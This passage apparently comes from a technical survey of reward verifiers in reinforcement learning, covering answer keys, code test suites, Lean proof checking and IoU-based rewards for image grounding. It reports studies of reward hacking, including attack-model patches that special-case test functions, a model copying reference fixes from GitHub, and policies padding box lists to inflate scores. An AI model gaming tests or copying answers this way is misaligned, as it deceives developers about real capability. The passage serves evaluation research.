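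A key can also be incomplete, listing only one of a problem's several valid answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a training set that earlier researchers had deliberately filled with model answers they had judged wrong. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of these answers because they appeared to be correct. The earlier researchers had missed them because some keys were incomplete and some comparisons failed to recognise equivalent answers.

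Zhu and Kang also found errors in 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. They trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones, and accuracy was 5–12% lower with the originals. This is direct evidence that ordinary human errors in a key harm training, although few datasets are likely to have as many errors as BIRD.

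When a program generates the answer key, one mistake in the program can make many answers wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports such a mistake in a benchmark of tax calculations. The program omitted a rule that one line of the form can't fall below zero, and restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Developers often use another model to look for bad keys. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, had a language model solve each question and kept the question if the solution matched the key. About 80% of questions passed on the first attempt, and another 8% passed because at least one of four further attempts matched. The remaining 12% included questions with wrong keys and questions that were too hard for the model, so a filter like this can remove the problems from which a policy would learn most. It also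 keeps a question with a wrong key if the model gives the same wrong answer.

Such filtering can still be worthwhile. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), which built a set of mathematics problems with images, discarded 22,000 of 99,000 problems because the text was garbled, the image didn't match, or the answer differed from the one Google's Gemini gave. A model trained on the filtered data averaged 70.1% on mathematics benchmarks, and one trained on the unfiltered data averaged 67.9%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of wrong keys from that of garbled problems.

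### Why checkers mostly err by rejecting

A correct answer can take many forms, and a rule-based checker rejects any form that its rules can't match to the key. A wrong answer passes only if the key is wrong or a rule is too loose, as with the tolerance of 0.0001. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. Policies can also learn to avoid some false rejections, and Gupta and Joshi cite some that learned to add `\boxed{}` to their answers because Math-Verify then accepted them.

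Outside mathematics, more answers involve units, conventions and ordinary words, and a programmer can't list all their equivalent forms. Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with judging models and found that the rule-based checkers recognised fewer than 60% of the correct answers to general science questions.

In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues found that the grader caused 88 of the 130 apparent errors they examined on the two benchmarks with purely rule-based graders. On a third benchmark, whose grader also uses a language model, it caused 3 of 22. One rule-based grader scored answers by the number of edits needed to turn the answer into the key. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the key, √6P/18. On the benchmark that used this grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the researchers replaced the grader and removed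 faulty questions.

Wrongly rejected answers become a bigger problem as models get stronger, for two reasons. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways. They also make fewer real errors, so the checker's errors account for a larger share of rejections. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong response and, on average, 10% of correct ones. If 50 of 100 responses are correct, it rejects 50 wrong responses and 5 correct ones, so 9% of the rejections are mistakes. If 95 are correct, it rejects 5 wrong responses and 9.5 correct ones, so about two thirds of the rejections are mistakes. GRPO penalises each rejection more heavily when rejections are rarer, so a strong model may get its largest penalties for correct answers in an unexpected notation.

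## What do passed tests and checked proofs establish?

There are even more ways to write a correct program than a correct number, so a verifier for code runs the program instead of comparing it with a stored copy. A test gives the program an input and compares its output with the required one, and a test suite is a collection of tests.

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Here is a wrong response, followed by a suite of two tests:

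```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
```

The function passes both tests, but it also returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. A third test for 1900 would catch this, but it would still let through a function that returns False for every year divisible by 100, which is wrong for 2000. Adding tests rules out more wrong programs but never all of them, because for any finite suite, someone can write a program that looks up the tested years in a table and returns False for all the others.

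Passing tests proves only that a program works on the tested inputs. We usually infer that it works on other inputs too, because few programmers would write code that passes well-chosen tests but fails on other inputs. Training a model to pass tests weakens this inference, because it reinforces any code that passes, whether or not the code works on other inputs.

### All of the tests or a share of them

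The designer still has to turn the test results into a number. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward is the share of tests passed. With tests for the years 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000, the two schemes score four versions of the function as follows.

| Version of the function | Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
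| Correct rule | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| True if divisible by 4 | 3 of 4 (fails 1900) | 0 | 0.75 |
| True if divisible by 4 and not by 100 | 3 of 4 (fails 2000) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always False | 2 of 4 (fails 2024 and 2000) | 0 | 0.5 |

Partial credit helps when the policy can't yet solve the problem, because it provides a training signal, but that signal also makes wrong programs more probable. Suppose three of eight responses pass three tests and the other five always return False. All-or-nothing rewards are all zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, the three better responses get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these advantages are the same as if the three had been completely correct and the five had earned nothing.

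Suppose one response is correct, three pass three tests, and four always return False. An all-or-nothing reward gives the correct response +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Partial credit gives +1.98 to the correct response, +0.54 to each response that passes three tests, and −0.90 to each that always returns False. It therefore reinforces three incorrect responses even though the group contains a correct one.

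The share of tests passed can be a badly misleading measure of repairs to existing software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each task has one list of tests that should change from failing to passing and another list that should keep passing. An agent that changes nothing passes every test on the second list. If a task had 2 tests on the first list and 48 on the second, that agent would pass 96% of the tests.

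### How often wrong programs pass

Early programming benchmarks had few tests per problem. In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that the added tests lowered pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had.

More recent work has concentrated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, called an issue, and must submit a patch (a set of code changes). Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if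 at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks, of 49 | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a valid repair can differ from the reference on inputs that the issue doesn't mention. The last row is closest to the situation of a policy in training, which has no access to the reference. The 49 tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates for the whole benchmark may differ.

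Gupta and Joshi put the share of hackable tasks at 28.5%, a figure from the first version of this audit. Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks that seemed hackable, the attacking model had passed only by writing the reference fix. When a repair is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one.

Some of the accepted patches are tailored to the test rather than the problem. One applied special behaviour only when it detected a call from one of two test functions. Another set its security options only for the file names that appeared in the test. An attacker can get such patches past the tests, but coding agents trying to solve the issue may seldom write them.

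Rajan examined the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept 5,016 attempts because their patches passed the tests. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on an input the issue described. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in ordering or formatting. The same kind of audit on a more recent training set from NVIDIA found wrong fixes in 2.3% of 384 attempts. No person checked these judgments, and two reviewing models disagreed enough that the 6.9% figure could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%.

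Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a much higher figure for SWE-bench Verified. They strengthened the tests and reran patches from the 30 best agents, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent that had been first dropped to fifth.

That figure depends on the accuracy of the new tests. *SWE-ABS* used the reference patches to help generate them, which can produce tests that require behaviour specific to the reference patch. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found such tests in 53. They revised or removed them before the main evaluation, but any they missed would reject valid patches.

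### Tests that reject correct programs

The original tests of SWE-bench Verified also reject some valid repairs. OpenAI selected 138 tasks on which models had performed inconsistently and commissioned at least six reviews of each by experienced engineers. According to Rajan, the audit found that the tests for at least 59.4% of these tasks reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500, even if the other 362 are sound.

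The top system scored 78.8% on the benchmark in March 2026, which Yu and colleagues described as close to saturation. At that level, faults in the tests can affect scores as much as differences between the agents. An agent may fail because the tests require something the issue didn't describe, or pass because the tests missed an error.

Rajan also looked for signs that weak tests raise published scores. Across 134 public submissions, agents' pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all were easier for other models too. After allowing for this and combining three runs of the attack, Rajan still found a modest effect.

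SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, has had similar problems. An OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that wrong patches passed the tests on 23 of them. During the repair, the maintainers also found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked access to GitHub, only 237 of the 351 still passed. A copied patch can be correct, so testing the program's behaviour won't reveal the copying, but rewarding it teaches the policy to search for the answer.

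Writing tests by hand takes a lot of work. A model can write them instead, but its tests can be wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct solution if used as rewards. The causes included a wrong import path and an assertion that required the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

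*SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a benchmark of whether tests written by models accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. It has 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones for 619 tasks. Rajan reports that only 9.21% of the models' test suites did both. This figure may be somewhat too low, because the benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. A suite that caught a real error the official tests had missed would count as faulty.

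### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much a test suite that accepts wrong programs harms the policy by training the same models on the same problems with two different suites. The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some runs used these original tests as the reward, while others replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from MBPP+, an extended version. Zhang decided before collecting any results that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on new problems would count as negligible.

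Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 GRPO steps on 250 problems, with five runs using the original tests and five using the extended tests. The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But when both sets of models were scored with the extended tests on 292 held-out problems, those trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind, with 95% confidence that the loss was no more than 0.75 points. The higher training reward therefore came from lenient tests, with no matching gain in ability.

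The loss was small partly because many of the apparent false positives were correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the extended tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. In many of the other cases the extended tests were faulty, for example because they used an input that the task's rules excluded.

GRPO also limited the damage, because a wrong program that passes the tests gets no more advantage than the correct programs in its group. Among groups with at least one accepted response, only 11.9% had every accepted response fail the extended tests. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewarded responses that were wrong in these ways hardly changed during training. Zhang concludes that the policy was rewarded for mistakes it already made before training and had not learned to look for gaps in the tests.

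Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, gave broadly similar results. Zhang also trained them for 800 steps to see whether false positives would become more common later in training, and found no increase. But the experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four points for the Meta model.

These results don't show that leaky tests are harmless. The Qwen models gained less than 3 points on the held-out problems whichever suite they trained on, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. The models were also small and the programs short. A stronger policy may find gaps that these models couldn't, or tamper with the tests if it has access to them.

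The experiment also gives designers a way to find problems whose tests let incorrect responses pass, using little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 responses per problem from the untrained model and flagged every problem where at least one response passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded responses to the flagged problems failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% for the other problems.

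### What Lean certifies

A proof can settle infinitely many cases at once, which no test suite can do. When the verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, the policy receives a statement in Lean's formal language and must write a proof in the same language. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the permitted axioms. If a proof about all natural numbers overlooks the case of 0, the kernel rejects it.

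The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that someone first has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation says what that person meant. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof can establish a different statement from the one intended.

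One combinatorics problem in their audit involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence, which is the shortest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. To make N the smallest period, the formal version required that no smaller number be a period. But its definition allowed a shift of 0, which leaves every sequence unchanged. This made 0 a period of every sequence, so no sequence with a positive N could meet the requirement. A theorem about all sequences that meet an impossible requirement is true regardless of its conclusion. A policy could therefore earn the full reward by pointing out the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics.

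Lean's arithmetic can also change what a statement means. Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0 to avoid undefined expressions, so x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions are consistent, and mathematicians who use Lean know about them, but a translator who forgets them can turn a false claim into a true one or the reverse.

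Such errors can go unnoticed until someone proves the statement. Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that no one caught the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

A faulty translation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. If this statement were used as a training task, every response would receive a reward of 0, including a correct formal proof of the real theorem.

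Faults in the software around the kernel are rarer, but they matter for training because a policy may find them. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without the kernel checking a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released comparator, a stricter checking program that accepts only a conservative set of axioms.

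### How common faulty statements are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks. These contained about 10,000 problems, counting the different versions in circulation, and the checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about a possible fault, such as a division where the statement doesn't rule out dividing by zero. For 398 findings, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other.

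Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions of a benchmark and many warnings are false alarms. A language model's review of the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, reduced its findings from 427 to 277. ProverBench also accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults, mostly because it used axioms or placeholders that a model could cite in place of a proof. But the checks can't detect a formal statement that is sound but answers a different question, so the true number of faulty translations could be higher than the proven count.

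Faulty translations of problems can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Other translations left out part of the problem, which made it easier. Pass rates fell when the researchers tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark with such translations.

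Translation is a bigger problem when a model does it during training. To use Lean on a question in ordinary language, a system has to turn the question and the policy's answer into a formal statement before trying to prove it. Gupta and Joshi cite a system of this kind with a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Rule-based checkers that compare an answer with a key reach at least 99% in mathematics. Lean's kernel is very unlikely to have accepted that many invalid proofs, so most of the errors probably came from the translation. These errors make the verifier as a whole unreliable, although it does not need an answer key.

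### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal checking can help assess solutions to open problems, which have no answer key. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to such problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, and people or judging models have to assess the rest.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. All three resulted from a single mistake, and more than half of the papers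 had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one without code anyway.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.

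Even when the code states the main theorem, someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the one in the paper. This is easy for the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem but can be very hard in current research. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

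That reasoning works for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. It fails for statements like the one about periods, where the proof is possible only because the definition is faulty.

Even a correct formal statement can cover less than the papers it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the formal theorem doesn't include the papers' claim that there are infinitely many such spaces. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from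 the main paper, so mathematicians still have to check the paper's argument.

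## How does overlap with a labelled box stand in for finding the right object?

A photograph comes with no test suite or proof checker. If the task is to find the dog in it, someone draws a box around the dog, and the verifier compares the policy's box with that label. Requiring an exact match would reject almost every response, because even two careful people rarely draw the same box to the pixel. The verifier instead measures how closely the boxes agree, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

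$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the true box runs from (0,0) to (10,10), with area 100. A box of the same size shifted 2 to the right overlaps it by 8 × 10 = 80. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120 ≈ 0.67. A box that starts in the right place but is twice as wide gets 100/200 = 0.5. A near miss that starts at x = 11 and a far miss that starts at x = 100 both get 0, because neither overlaps the true box.

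The code for this is short but easy to get wrong. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that it must set negative side lengths to zero, or a malformed box can earn a nonsense reward. A well-formed box can also earn one. For a box from (20,20) to (30,30), the code computes the overlap width as the smaller right edge minus the larger left edge, which is 10 − 20 = −10, and the height is also −10. If it multiplies these without first setting them to zero, it gets an overlap of 100 and a union of 100, and returns a perfect IoU of 1 for a box that doesn't touch the dog.

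### Threshold, raw overlap or generalised IoU

The designer still has to turn the overlap into a reward. A threshold reward is 1 if the IoU reaches a set value, often 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The raw IoU can also serve as the reward. A third option is generalised IoU, which Hamid Rezatofighi and colleagues introduced in 2019. It subtracts a penalty for the empty space in the smallest box $C$ that encloses both of the others:

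$$\mathrm{GIoU}=\mathrm{IoU}-\frac{|C|-|A\cup B|}{|C|}$$

For the near miss, the enclosing box has an area of 210 and the two boxes cover 200 of it, so the score is 0 − 10/210 ≈ −0.05. For the far miss, the enclosing box has an area of 1,100, so the score is 0 − 900/1,100 ≈ −0.82.

| Predicted box | Threshold at 0.5 | Raw IoU | Generalised IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the true box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
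| Shifted by 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Twice as wide | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Starts at x = 11 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Starts at x = 100 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

The threshold reward does not increase when the policy improves a box that already passes. Raw IoU does, but if all the boxes in a group miss the labelled box, they all score 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them. Generalised IoU still provides a signal in that case, though not always a useful one. If the photograph contains three dogs and the policy picks the wrong one, generalised IoU gives a higher score to a dog next to the right one than to a dog across the room, although both answers are equally wrong.

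The rule can also change during training. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a method for locating findings in medical images, bases its reward schedule on how well the model is performing.

### How GRPO treats small differences

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a tiny difference in overlap can count as much as the difference between a hit and a miss. Suppose two of four responses have an IoU of 0.90 and two have 0.91. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Two complete misses and two perfect boxes would also get −1 and +1.

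| Reward and update | IoUs of 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 | IoUs of 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IoU, divided by the standard deviation | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Raw IoU, not divided | −0.005, −0.005, +0.005, +0.005 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| Threshold at 0.5, divided | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

For an object 100 pixels wide, sliding the box sideways by about half a pixel can raise the IoU from 0.90 to 0.91. If the labels are that precise, GRPO's scaling helps the policy refine boxes that are already good. If the labels are accurate only to a pixel or two, the policy gets a full-size update for a difference that may only reflect how someone drew the label.

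*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. That variance is 10,000 times smaller in the 0.90 and 0.91 group than in the group of hits and misses. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone screens, reports that when a group's standard deviation was close to zero, small changes in it sometimes caused sharp spikes in the size of the update.

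A threshold removes the problem for clearly good boxes, but it moves the sharp distinction to the threshold, where an IoU of 0.49 counts as wrong and 0.51 as right. Another remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as the change in the Dr. GRPO variant. *DAPO*'s filter for groups with identical rewards wouldn't help, because graded rewards are rarely identical.

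Leaving out the division can cause problems when a reward has several parts, as box rewards usually do. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Trained with ordinary GRPO, the model used the correct format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Trained without the division, it did so 0% of the time, although its average accuracy fell by less than a point.

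Many implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero, but this does little to stop tiny differences in IoU from producing large advantages. *GroundAnything* (2026), a system for locating objects and text in images, adds 0.000001 to the variance. For IoUs of 0.900 and 0.901, this reduces the size of the advantages from 1 to about 0.45. But the system normalises each part of the reward separately, adds the parts, and normalises the sum again. If the part not based on IoU is equal across the group, the second normalisation brings the advantages back to almost 1.

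*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* deliberately stretches near-equal scores apart before adding several criteria together, so that a criterion with similar scores can still affect the ranking. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, 0.90 and 0.91 become 0.5 and 1, while 0.10 and 0.11 become 0 and 0.5. The cut-off prevents the best response in a group from getting full credit when every response failed.

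### Training a model to find one object

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used raw IoU and a format reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the object that a phrase describes. The paper compared this method with supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the labelled boxes. On the validation set of RefCOCO, one of the datasets used for training, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 90.6% after 600 steps of reinforcement learning and stayed at 88.7% after supervised training.

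The gap was larger on LISA-Grounding, whose questions need more reasoning, such as working out which football player is the goalkeeper. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised training lowered it to 54.8%. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning generally worked better than supervised training on visual tasks, but that encouraging the model to reason for longer didn't always help.

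More training can also undo some of the gain. In a RefCOCO run by Verma, IoU rose from 0.321 to 0.881 by step 44 and then fell to 0.790 by step 84.

An overlap reward seems to add much less after extensive supervised training. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to answer questions about sequences of medical images, such as which region has changed between two scans. They first trained the models on about 150,000 examples, each with a labelled box and a written explanation, and then used GRPO with IoU and format rewards. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average IoU by only 0.37 points out of 100. The model gained 3.1 points on tracking an object through a sequence but lost 4.55 on concept grounding. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points on average and had no such loss. In further development runs with three random seeds,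 the average changed by less than 0.1 points.

The reward can be simple. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) first tried a reward with six components and 15 adjustable parameters for a model that revises its box over several steps. Training was unstable, partly because the components cancelled each other out. It became stable when the reward was reduced to the IoU of the final box plus a small bonus for valid boxes.

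### Scoring several objects

If a photograph contains two dogs and the policy draws three boxes, the verifier must first match boxes to dogs. A common method takes the policy's boxes in order of confidence, highest first, and matches each to the labelled box it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches a threshold. Each labelled box can be matched only once, so a second box around the same dog counts as wrong.

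Average precision (AP) turns these matches into a score. Suppose the first and third boxes are right and the second is wrong. When the verifier reaches the first dog, the only box so far is right, so precision is 1. When it reaches the second dog, two of three boxes are right, so precision is 2/3. In its simplest form, AP is the average of these values, (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83, with any dog the policy missed counted as 0. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object categories, and often over several IoU thresholds.

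Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, used mAP to evaluate their models but trained them with a simpler reward, the sum of three parts. The first is the average IoU of the predicted boxes, with unmatched boxes counted as 0. The second rewards high confidence in matched boxes and low confidence in unmatched ones. The third rewards the correct format. The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on a scale of 0 to 100.

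| Test | Measure | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 common categories, 1 training image each | mAP | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| 8 common categories, 8 training images each | mAP | 19.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| 15 categories absent from training | mAP | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| Questions that need reasoning | Average IoU | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |

A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.0 on the eight common categories before training. With four training images per category, it reached 54.3 after reinforcement learning and 44.1 after supervised training. The reinforcement learning runs also required the model to reason before giving its boxes, so the reward may not explain the whole advantage.

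Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, repeated the unseen-category test with different categories and training images. The advantage over supervised training fell from 17.7 to 11.2 points for the small model and from 10.1 to 5.4 for the larger one. With eight training images per category, matching thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave an mAP of 45.1, 47.4 and 43.6. This fits their explanation that a low threshold accepts poor matches and a high one leaves too few boxes with a reward. The differences between thresholds are small compared with the 17-point advantage over supervised training.

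As written, the *Visual-RFT* reward can rise when the policy leaves out an object, because it averages over the boxes the policy draws rather than the objects in the photograph. Suppose the policy finds one dog with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, and another with an IoU of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.7. The reward is 0.7 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.5. If the policy leaves out the second dog, the reward rises to 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7. The published results don't suggest that this did much harm, since mAP, which penalises missed objects, rose substantially.

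AP has the opposite weakness. In the example with three boxes, adding a wrong fourth box to the end of the list leaves the score at 0.83, because both dogs have already been found. Shen and colleagues found that using AP as the reward encouraged policies to draw surplus boxes. Their prompts listed several descriptions, including one to three that matched nothing in the picture. The standard scoring code ignored every category without a labelled object in that picture, so boxes for absent objects did not lower the score. The policy learned to draw boxes for everything on the list, and its responses grew much longer.

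The test requested all 80 categories in the dataset and did count these boxes. Shen and colleagues fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of labelled objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

If an image has two labelled dogs and the policy predicts eight boxes, it keeps only a quarter of its mAP reward. The factor that reduces the reward doesn't penalise predicting too few boxes, but mAP already does.

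| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, mAP reward with the factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

Training on mAP alone therefore lowered test mAP, because the scoring code treated absent objects differently in training and testing. Verma argues that IoU is hard to game because the policy can't increase overlap with the true box without locating the object better. That is roughly true for one box and one label. With several objects, the designer also needs a rule for combining the overlaps, and the policy can exploit that rule.

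### Masks, video and screen clicks

A box fits some shapes badly. For example, a box around a rope that runs diagonally across a picture contains mostly background. Segmentation instead uses a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, and we calculate IoU by counting pixels. If the true mask has 1,000 pixels, the predicted mask has 900 and they share 800, the IoU is 800/1,100 ≈ 0.73.

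Language models don't usually write out masks pixel by pixel. When testing on questions that need reasoning, Liu and colleagues passed each predicted box to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which draws a mask from it. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the masks' average IoU rose from 25.3 to 34.4 after training with a reward that used only boxes. A designer could use the mask's IoU as the reward instead, but the policy would then lose reward whenever SAM drew a bad mask from a good box.

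For events in video, the same calculation works on time intervals. If a goal celebration lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the policy answers 12 to 22, the intervals share 8 seconds and together cover 12, so the IoU is 0.67. A policy that can't find the event can answer with the whole video. In a 60-second video, that earns 10/60 ≈ 0.17, while a short guess that misses the event earns 0. If the event fills 48 of the 60 seconds, answering with the whole video earns 0.8. The training data therefore needs events that are short compared with the video. It also needs labelled boxes that are small compared with the picture, because a policy can draw a box around the whole picture.

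For clicks on a screen, the usual label is the box around the button, and the simplest reward is 1 for a click inside the box and 0 for a click outside. This matches how most interfaces work, since a click near the edge of a button has the same effect as one in the middle. A reward based on distance from the centre doesn't match as well. If a button is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, a click 45 pixels to the right of the centre works and a click 15 pixels above the centre misses, but the miss gets the higher reward because it is closer to the centre.

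Distance is useful when every click in a group misses, because the policy can still learn which one came closest. One compromise gives full reward anywhere inside the box and partial reward outside it, decreasing with distance from the edge. Unlike a reward based on distance from the centre, this never scores a miss above a hit. But with GRPO, the closest miss in a group without hits still gets a positive advantage. Even a click inside the box can fail, for example if a pop-up covers the button. Detecting that requires checking the program's state after the click.

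### What a high overlap can hide

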